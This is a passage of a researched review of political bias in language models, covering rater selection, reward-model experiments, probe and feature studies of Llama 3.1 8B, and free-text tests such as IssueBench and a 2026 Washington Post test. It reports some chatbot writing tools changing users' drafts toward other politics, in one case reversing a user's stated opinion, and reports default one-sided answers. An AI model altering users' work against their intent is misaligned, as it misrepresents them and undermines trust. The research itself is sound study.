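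OpenAI chose labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers. Candidates had to flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political text, and rank several answers to the same prompt. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments on both tasks. The ratings may therefore reflect the researchers' sense of what is offensive as much as the labelers'.

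Few of the ratings could have involved politics. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, a category much broader than politics, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment.

The raters have also changed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which covers an earlier OpenAI project, describes its raters as more likely to be white and American. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that ChatGPT users around the world can now give feedback, and that OpenAI discloses few details about how it collects ratings. A survey of 19 contractors therefore provides little evidence about who shaped the later models.

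### What OpenAI told its raters

In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was biased, OpenAI published part of its instructions to raters, whom it calls reviewers. According to *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI explicitly instructed reviewers not to favor any political group and considered any bias that emerged anyway a bug. Some of the guidance was very general, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics".

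The July 2022 guidelines have a section on "culture war" topics, including abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*, Fortune). ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels if asked. It was not supposed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

If the raters followed these rules, their ratings should have made ChatGPT more neutral. But they still had to make some political decisions, because they had to judge which topics were controversial. A rater who thinks same-sex marriage is settled but gun control is controversial will reward a clear position on the first and a balanced answer on the second. A rater with different politics might do the opposite, and both would believe they were following the rules.

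OpenAI called its reviewers' demographics a potential source of bias and said it was working on sharing them in aggregate. That is a reason to take the explanation seriously, but not evidence of an effect.

### Experiments that change the raters

The most direct test is to tune the same model on ratings from different groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They tuned seven models with DPO on ratings from liberals and, separately, on an equal number from conservatives.

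Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how toxic, helpful or stereotyped they found the answers. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but no differently on toxicity. That gap is not trivial, since tuning on everyone's emotional awareness ratings improved the score by only about 8 points.

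The experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that raters' politics can affect how a model talks to people. It did not measure positions on policy, so it does not show that liberal raters make a model support higher taxes. Raters with the same politics also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing a rater's politics therefore probably does not help much in predicting an individual rating.

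Raters might also pass on their political views without rating any political answers. If liberals and conservatives prefer different writing styles, a model could learn one group's style and pick up the opinions that usually go with it. One small experiment tested this with nationality instead of party. It used DPO to train copies of a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, each on ratings from Americans, Britons, Chileans or Mexicans. Each copy trained on about 600 pairs of answers from neutral conversations in PRISM, then answered the GlobalOpinionQA survey.

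None of the copies became reliably closer to opinion in its raters' country. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, even the ones with Chilean and Mexican raters. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, for instance in how often they used colons. The result is evidence against raters' opinions transferring strongly through neutral text. A larger model or more ratings might still reveal a weak effect, and raters' party could have a different effect from their nationality.

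The best evidence that raters *could* move a model's politics still comes from *Value Drifts*, which used artificial data where the two answers in each pair always took opposite sides. Paired answers seldom take opposite sides in ordinary preference data. Raters' politics could explain the lean of commercial chatbots only if companies had collected many more ratings of clearly opposed political answers than the public data sets contain.

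### What reward models score highly

A reward model gives every answer a numerical score, so researchers can check it for a political lean without questioning a chatbot. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it distort the market.

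Three open reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, were trained on standard preference data. On average, each scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider in the larger models. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Part of the gap could come from the statements themselves. GPT-3.5 leaned left in several of the tests described earlier, and it may have written better versions of the left's positions. In the pair on LGBTQ+ rights, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights and protections for everyone, while the right-leaning one objects that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that simply favors friendly wording would score the left-leaning statement higher.

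Fulay and colleagues read samples of the pairs and found no mislabeled statements. They also had another model, Gemma, classify all the statements. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones a 65% probability of being conservative. The right-leaning statements were therefore less distinctive, but neither check tested whether the two sides were equally well argued.

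*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models, including UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, with real people on 493 OpinionQA questions. The study scored every possible answer to each question and converted the scores into probabilities. The reward models, however, best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also closely matched people with incomes under $30,000, and were less similar to groups with more extreme political views.

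This may reflect noise rather than contradict the finding of a left lean. People with low incomes were also among the best matches for the base models in OpinionQA, where noise was a likely reason. The same could happen here if a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers to a question. Elle found that the seven models ranked the demographic groups in a similar order, which we would also expect if most of them produced fairly even probabilities.

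Comparing a reward model's scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements is closer to how developers use these models, because tuning depends on which of two answers scores higher. But a tuned model does not always adopt its reward model's preferences, as Ryan and colleagues found with Starling.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Ordinary preference data mixes helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and the raters' tastes. To isolate honesty, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Their four data sets covered school science (SciQ), facts from Wikipedia (FEVER), common misconceptions and other tricky questions (TruthfulQA), and simple facts that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

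The researchers trained each of the 12 combinations of model and data set five times, on different portions of the data. In 11 of the 12, the left-leaning political statements got higher scores on average. The lean usually grew with model size, and here the models of different sizes had the same training data.

The researchers had not expected this, and they checked two possible explanations. One was that some of the facts were political, so they searched for political keywords and read the matches, which amounted to about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets. SciQ, for example, had 35 items on climate change. Before the training runs, they removed all the political items they found, so these could not have caused the result.

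The other possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize the word and seem to favor the left. To test this, the researchers trained a program that only counts words and short phrases. It reproduced the lean for the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini had written, so style may explain that result. For the other three data sets, its scores had no clear relationship to the reward models' scores, which rules out simple word patterns there but not subtler features, such as an academic tone.

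Fulay and colleagues also estimated the lean by topic. These figures combine their estimates for the overall lean and for each topic. A positive number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.371 | 0.066 |
| Renewable energy | 0.860 | 0.111 |
| Gun control | 0.715 | 0.045 |
| Labor unions | 0.669 | 0.232 |
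| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.538 | 0.124 |
| Death penalty | 0.483 | −0.151 |
| Immigration | 0.349 | 0.101 |
| Taxation | −0.125 | −0.031 |

As a rough guide, the Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap of 1.371 into a win rate of about 80% for the left-leaning statement. The largest gap in the last column, 0.232, converts to 56%, and several others there are close enough to zero to be chance. The lean from training on facts is therefore small, though consistent in direction. Both kinds of reward model slightly favored the right on taxes, and those trained on facts also did so on the death penalty.

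It is strange that training on facts about biology and Wikipedia entries affects scores for labor unions. In *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Fulay discusses two possible explanations. Either no data set is completely objective, or the models already associate truth with certain political views and training on facts brings this out. The second seems more likely to explain the result for unions, since the factual training data contained almost nothing about them. Pythia's original training text leaned left by Ceron and colleagues' count, so the models could have learned this association before any tuning.

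Fulay and colleagues did not train a reward model on an unrelated goal, such as preferring short sentences, so their experiment cannot settle whether training for truthfulness caused the lean. If a model trained on an unrelated goal leaned the same way, the cause would be the base model or the political statements, not truthfulness. They say that other objectives might produce more or less bias.

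The effect of model size is similarly ambiguous. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger chat models also agreed more with left-leaning German parties in the Wahl-O-Mat quiz. As with the Political Compass, this may only be because larger models understand the statements better.

### The argument that harmless, honest models must lean left

Some writers think the lean follows from the goals of tuning, whoever the raters are. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the strongest version of this claim. His argument can be laid out in four premises, the last of which he mostly takes for granted:

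1. Developers train chatbots to be harmless and honest as well as helpful.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding harm and unfairness, which liberals stress more than conservatives do. Developers' guidelines leave out conservative priorities such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
3. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which people on the right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
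4. A model with these goals will apply them to political questions and take sides accordingly.

He concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a problem are arguing against alignment itself.

Developers do state the goals described in the first premise, but that does not show that these goals caused the lean. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first during training. Hagendorff also writes that political bias seems to enter during tuning and is not simply absorbed from internet text, citing studies by Rozado and by Faulborn and colleagues. Neither study can support that claim, because the base models' answers were too noisy. The free-text comparisons suggest that base models already lean somewhat left before any harmlessness training.

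The second premise draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into a few basic types. According to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh these more equally with loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives therefore also care about harm, but they often disagree with liberals about what the harm is. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle disputes over abortion or gun control, because an opponent of abortion sees it as harming a child, and an opponent of gun control may worry about people who can't defend themselves.

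Developers' definitions of harm are also less one-sided than the premise requires. In the instructions for evaluating InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to consider damage to the environment and biased language against particular groups. But the same list includes damage to property, harm to institutions and promoting illegal activity, all of which conservatives also worry about. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the answers.

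The premise is more convincing for race and gender than for economics. Rules against demeaning groups probably exclude some right-wing statements about race and gender, and ChatGPT cited possible harm when it refused to draw right-wing images about racial equality and transgender acceptance. It is much less clear why avoiding harm would lead a model to favor a higher minimum wage. Chat models also lean left on economics in most tests, so harmlessness is at best a partial explanation.

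### Facts and values

The honesty premise is strongest for factual questions that one party's supporters get wrong more often. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and an honest chatbot should say so even if more Republicans than Democrats disagree. Hagendorff cites research linking denial of climate change and vaccine effectiveness to the far right. If a test counts accurate answers to such questions as liberal, part of the lean it measures is accuracy, and removing that part would make the chatbot less accurate.

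Most questions in political tests, however, depend on values as well as facts. Examples include how much people should pay now to limit warming later and how strict gun laws should be. Researchers can study whether background checks reduce shootings, but their results can't determine how much inconvenience to gun owners a given reduction is worth. An honest model could report the evidence and leave that judgment to the user.

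Experts do not always side with the left, either. Most economists doubt that rent control increases the supply of good, affordable housing, yet the left-leaning recommendations in Rozado's European study often mentioned rent control. Those answers would have been less left-wing if the models had followed expert consensus.

Hagendorff cites the experiment with reward models trained on facts as support for the honesty premise, but its results by topic fit the premise poorly. If respect for scientific consensus caused the lean, climate change should show one of the largest gaps. But the gap for labor unions was more than three times as large, and on the death penalty the right-leaning statements scored higher. A better test would score factual and value questions separately, to see whether training on facts affects only the factual ones.

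### Does harmlessness require taking sides?

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a model can avoid harm by not taking a side. OpenAI asked for this in its guidelines for controversial topics.

Tam's results also show that a model can go through safety training and still present both sides, which counts against the claim that such training must push models left. Llama 3.1 tended to list several perspectives when the prompts were open-ended sentence openings. Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may be an artifact of tests that force a model to agree or disagree, but that can't fully explain it, since Rozado and others also found a lean in free text.

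Hagendorff accepts that developers might approximate neutrality, but thinks true neutrality is neither feasible nor desirable because it would mean indifference to harm. This is a fair objection to treating vaccine myths or racial hatred as one side of a debate, but a weak one to presenting both sides on tax rates, where neither position denies that harm matters. Developers such as OpenAI do not accept his conclusion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction".

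Grok is a possible counterexample, since some tests have not placed it on the left. Hagendorff could reply that Grok is not properly aligned, but if a chatbot must lean left to count as aligned, no chatbot could be a counterexample to the argument.

A more modest explanation is that companies want to avoid controversy. Luca Rettenberger, who tested open models with the Wahl-O-Mat, told Communications of the ACM that models are typically trained to be as uncontroversial as possible, and that right-leaning views are often more contentious. This could explain a left lean even if right-wing answers do no harm. But on some of Echelon's cultural questions, the more popular answer was not the liberal one. The explanation therefore works only if companies judge controversy by the standards of a narrower group than the public, such as their own staff or the press, and nobody has tested that.

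Hagendorff's argument plausibly explains some liberal answers about race and gender, but showing that safety training caused those answers would require comparing tuning runs that differ only in their harmlessness examples.

### Educated writers and older chatbots

Tuning teaches a model to write like a careful, well-educated professional. Educated people who write online tend to be left of center, so a model that imitates their style may adopt their politics too. Other traits that developers encourage, such as politeness toward minorities, may also be more common in left-leaning text. On this view, tuning can move a model left even if nobody rewards political answers, because the base model has already learned which opinions tend to appear in each kind of writing.

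This would explain why tuning on mostly nonpolitical examples could move a model left, and why removing the examples that seemed to cause the lean hardly changed it in Rosser and Lee's experiment. It would also fit the left lean of reward models trained on facts, if they learned to favor text that sounds like a textbook. But this evidence is all indirect. In the experiment with raters from four countries, style changed slightly but opinions did not change reliably, which is mild evidence against the explanation. A direct test would tune two copies of a model on the same nonpolitical answers, written in an academic style for one and a plain style for the other.

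There is better evidence that training on older chatbots' answers pushes models left. Many developers do this to save money. In *Value Drifts*, models trained on Alpaca, a set of such answers, moved toward liberal positions on abortion and the death penalty, though the politics of the answers may not have been the only reason.

A model may even pick up traits from training text that seems unrelated to them. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. If political leanings spread this way, removing political examples from the training data would not stop them. But the effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models, so it probably matters little when a Llama model is trained on ChatGPT's answers.

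Copying from older chatbots also cannot explain where the lean began, because the first chatbots had no older ones to copy. Training on an older chatbot's answers can also pass on a tendency to avoid taking sides as easily as it passes on opinions, as happened with GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat.

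## What tuning changes inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from the text that models write. Researchers can also examine an open model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Comparing these numbers before and after tuning may show whether tuning removed the base model's political associations, changed them, or only kept them out of the text.

### Finding a political direction

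Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

The h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. Training finds the weights that best predict a known label, such as the party of the person who wrote the text. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a text's activations lie along that direction.

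*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) looked for such directions in three tuned models. The researchers had each model begin a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of Congress, and trained probes to predict how conservative each person's voting record was. The best probe in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the voting records, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The same probes predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they were not relying only on memorized facts about individual politicians.

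A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used this information, Kim and colleagues pushed the activations along the directions they had found while the models wrote essays on issues such as immigration and gun control. The essays became more liberal or more conservative depending on the push. Without it, the three models' essays were slightly liberal on average. The researchers did not test base models, so they could not tell whether tuning produced the directions or the liberal lean.

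In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.935, meaning that given one random tweet from each party, it scores the Republican tweet higher 93.5% of the time. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance. Tam chose layer 18 because the probe's direction was stable by that point and enough layers remained for a change there to affect the text.

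This direction separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones, which is not quite the same as separating right from left. Attacks on the Biden administration, for example, mark a tweet as Republican whatever policy it is about. A single direction can also blur different issues. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In one Llama model, right-wing statements about free markets overlapped with left-wing statements about civil liberties.

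### The same prompts before and after tuning

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others concerned history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The probe then scored the layer 18 activations for each prompt, with positive scores on the Republican side:

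| Partisan score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.5 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The tuned model's scores are much closer together than the base model's. The base model's highest score comes from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but leaving that prompt out would lower the base model's standard deviation only to about 0.20.

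Tuning also changed the text the model wrote. The base model usually took a side, though not always the same one. It continued the abortion prompt with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The tuned model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. It described Medicare for All as a proposed reform and explained what the reform would do. Both models gave similar cooking advice on the steak prompt. Tam judged all 84 of the tuned model's replies neutral but reports no ratings by other readers.

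The narrower range of scores is harder to interpret than the change in the text, because Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model. A direction learned from one version of a model may mean little in the other, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as Republican or Democratic. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after tuning, but the direction associated with refusing requests changed. In one test, the tuned model refused every harmless request when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% when the base model's was added. Nobody has shown whether tuning changes the partisan direction or leaves it nearly the same.

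The format of the prompts could also have narrowed the scores. Most of the tuned model's published replies restart the sentence instead of finishing it, which suggests that Tam sent the prompts as chat messages. Chat messages all end with the same marker. If Tam read the activations at that marker, the tuned model's activations would be more alike across prompts, regardless of how tuning had affected its politics.

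### Which features are active

A probe reduces the model's activations to one number. To see what contributes to that number, Tam trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small selection of components called features. It had 32,768 features and could use only 64 at a time. Each feature is active on relatively few texts, so a researcher can often guess what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

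Tam ranked the features by how well they separated the parties, then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each top feature. Five of these features seemed to represent recognizable political content. All 30 tweets for one feature were Republican and attacked Biden, and all 30 for another were Democratic and promoted progressive legislation.

These five features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the tuned model. Across all the prompts, the tuned model used 244 features, compared with 706 in the base model. On an average prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features.

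Tam takes this as evidence that tuning keeps policy content out of the processing that produces an answer. But the features were not very active or very specific in the base model either. One that Tam linked to social justice was active on prompts about abortion and the American Civil Liberties Union, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam picked the five features by hand, so other features may carry political content in the tuned model.

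The autoencoder learned these features from the tuned model's activations on congressional tweets, so they must still exist in that model, even though the 84 prompts did not activate them. This suggests that tuning left political knowledge in place. The zero activations on the prompts are weaker evidence that tuning switched it off.

*When Models Refuse* (Kabir, 2025) offers a different explanation for the lack of political features. A set of 126 political statements activated 4,412 different features in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 18,458 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama also often refused when told to answer as a conservative, whereas Gemma usually complied. Gemma refused more often when Kabir disabled a small set of its political features. Some of Llama's caution may reflect a limited ability to argue a conservative position rather than a rule against doing so. The feature counts are weak evidence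 for this, because the autoencoders used to identify the features came from different projects, and Llama's was trained on the base model rather than the tuned one.

### A Republican score and a balanced answer

Nearly all of the tuned model's scores were on the Republican side. They averaged 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republicans' tweets. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the model, even when discussing steak, sounded more Republican than Republican members of Congress.

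Tam used the autoencoder to split the average score into parts:

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constant, the same for every prompt | 0.114 |
| Active features | 0.041 |
| Error in rebuilding the activations | 0.013 |

The constant makes up about two-thirds of the score. Tam argues that it marks where an average congressional tweet falls on the scale. But Democrats' tweets averaged −0.086 and Republicans' 0.080, so the average of all the tweets must lie between those numbers, and the constant lies outside that range. Whatever its source, the constant is the same for abortion and for steak, so it cannot reflect a position on either.

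The active features pointing toward Republicans and those pointing toward Democrats almost canceled out, and most of the remainder came from one feature. The tweets that activated it most covered many subjects but shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Of the 20 that Tam classified, 18 were by Republicans. Tuning trains a model to write in this organized way, and the probe scores the style as slightly Republican because Republicans used it more on Twitter.

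This is a convincing reason not to call the tuned model right-leaning. It also shows that a probe meant to measure politics can easily measure style instead, which would be just as much of a problem if the scores had leaned Democratic.

The balanced answers also seem to contradict the many studies that found a left lean in tuned models. Tam blames the quizzes most of those studies used, which do not allow a balanced answer. But that does not explain why the forced answers so often fall on the left, and the probe and the features do not explain it either.

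### Hidden or removed

Tam next tested whether political features could still influence the text. For 12 prompts, Tam added the direction of one feature at a time to the activations of both models while they wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model kept describing what the programs are designed to do. Tam concludes that tuning had stopped the partisan directions from influencing the text.

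The published examples are less clear than this suggests. With the progressive feature added, the base model supported diversity programs and abortion access, but it had supported both without any intervention. Only the "joke" reply is an obvious change of side. Tam acknowledges that the tuned model's wording also shifted slightly. With the progressive feature added, it wrote that diversity programs address "historical and systemic barriers", as their supporters would. Tam also notes that the partisan scores moved by the same amount in both models, but this follows from adding the same numbers to each and is not evidence of how either model works.

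"Cut" is also too strong a word, because *The Amplifying Mirror* had already shown that pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction could change its text, sometimes reversing its position. A single feature moves the score much less than the whole direction does, so the features may have been too weak to overcome the tuned model's tendency to give balanced answers. In the earlier study, the tuned model took a side even after Tam had removed the partisan component, writing that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care", as if continuing an opinion article. The balance may therefore depend partly on whether the prompt looks like a question to an assistant or the start of someone else's text.

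Other researchers have also shifted the political answers of tuned models by changing the models' activations. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) did this in several languages. These results support the milder claim that tuning leaves partisan knowledge in the model but makes it less likely to appear in ordinary answers. Tam calls this functional neutrality and warns that it is fragile, because anything that brings back a partisan context may also bring back partisan text.

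A prompt alone can change the model's internal associations. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) measured where 9,493 common words fall on a liberal–conservative axis and on a good–bad axis inside the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. With no instructions, the correlation between the two positions was only 0.02. When told to respond as a liberal Democrat, the model placed words closer to "liberal" also closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When told to respond as a conservative Republican, it showed the reverse association, about as strongly. Seven other tuned models changed in similar ways.

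The tuned model can thus organize words as either side would, and by default it favors neither. That fits the idea of hidden structure, although Kozlowski and colleagues did not test base models. They also trained probes to detect true statements while the model had no persona. These probes gave politically slanted results when the model took on a partisan persona, so the same probe score can mean different things in different contexts.

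Tuning on openly partisan data can do more than hide a position. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-wing and right-wing copies of four models on one topic at a time, and the copies' positions on other topics moved as well. About 4% of the neurons differed strongly between the two kinds of copy on all six topics. Inserting these neurons' activations from a right-wing copy into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics. A few slanted examples on race or immigration might therefore affect answers about the economy. But Zhang and colleagues used deliberately one-sided data, unlike the data used to tune a commercial chatbot.

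The evidence that partisan structure survives behind neutral answers after ordinary tuning comes mainly from one small 2024 model. Meta tuned it without reinforcement learning, so a model tuned with PPO might differ internally. Tam also compares the model only before and after tuning, so the neutral style could have come from imitating balanced sample answers, as it did in the WildChat runs of *Value Drifts*, or from DPO.

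Researchers could test the claim further by training separate probes on the base model and on copies saved after each stage. They could also search for differences between the models automatically instead of choosing features by hand. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for doing this. The method was not designed to look for political features, but it found one for American exceptionalism and another for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

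## What chatbots write when they answer freely

Chatbots usually write explanations, essays or advice for their users. Since 2025, researchers and journalists outside the AI companies have tested finished chatbots on tasks closer to this everyday use than quizzes are. In most of these tests the chatbots still lean left, but how far depends heavily on the task, and recent versions of Grok sometimes lean right.

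### Americans rate the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had the public judge whether chatbots' answers leaned left or right, instead of scoring the answers themselves. They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

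On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. People rated OpenAI's models as leaning furthest left, about four times as far as Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

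One of Alibaba's models wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because "human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning.

The agreement between the parties is the study's main strength, because Democrats have little reason to call an answer slanted if they like it. But Hall accepts that people may see a true statement as biased, although most of the disagreement about the death penalty concerns values, not facts. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers. The models could therefore write balanced answers but often did not by default.

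### Essays, posts and rewritten drafts

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", all taken from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Each issue has a neutral form ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), which makes about 2.49 million prompts in total.

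The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight tuned models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Another language model labeled each answer as wholly for the issue, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, wholly against it, or a refusal. When it mislabeled an answer, it usually confused "wholly" with "mostly", and it almost never mistook support for opposition.

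With neutral prompts, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 issues, including the ethics of abortion, and favored one side on the other 111. The 111 include issues such as racism and domestic violence, on which hardly anyone wants a balanced essay. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favor of cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, issues that divide Americans.

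For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on the website iSideWith. They scored both from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favor. On 17 of the 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

On half of the 20 issues, the models were more one-sided than the voters of either party. Democrats on iSideWith were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. This resembles the "caricatures" of liberals that Santurkar and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, so the format alone does not explain that result. The comparison is limited because iSideWith's users are volunteers and the 20 issues are only those that both sources covered.

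Users can usually get a text arguing the other side by asking for it. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 issues when given positive prompts, and mostly negative texts on 197 when given negative ones. However, the more often it wrote favorably about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text about it on request. A user who asks for an essay against carbon cuts will therefore probably get one, but it will concede more to the opposing view than an essay in favor would. The journal version of *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2026) covers ten models and again finds all of them closer to Democrats.

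Chatbots may also change the politics of text people have already written. AInauten's *AI altering meaning of users' drafts on issues from abortion to climate* summarizes a Guardian report on a study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute. Tools from four companies, including Google and Mistral, usually made drafts on subjects such as gun control and climate more liberal, while Grok's changes leaned right. Mistral's tool turned a post calling climate change a hoax into a call for climate action. Sycophancy cannot explain that example, because the tool reversed an opinion the user had made plain in the draft.

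### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models with the questions from Westwood and his colleagues. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) used a *system prompt*, instructions that a model receives before the user's question, to tell the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. Schaul then read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

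OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

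Two chatbots with a conservative reputation gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 did so even though it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

The word limit drew the most criticism. Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, and few users set such a limit. Anthropic told the Post that Claude normally has more space to add context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. One critic reran the test and removed its conditions one by one. This table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments:

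| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions left out | 16% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, dropping the other system prompt instructions made a larger difference than dropping the word limit. One of those instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, but the tests of single sentences were too imprecise to confirm this.

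The last row leaves out questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the answer that the Post counted as theirs. For instance, the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and most Republicans would not say yes. The critic kept only the 19 questions, out of 30, on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one.

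The rerun shows that the 80% figure does not describe ChatGPT's usual answers, but it does not eliminate the lean. An answer can mention both sides and still favor one, so the critic also had two newer language models judge which side each answer favored. On the 19 remaining questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's showed at least a slight preference for the left. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, and only about one answer in ten was solidly left-wing overall.

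Every model had the same 30-word limit, and Gemini fit both sides into it nearly every time, so the limit alone cannot explain why GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments. The limit may show which argument a model keeps when it has room for only one.

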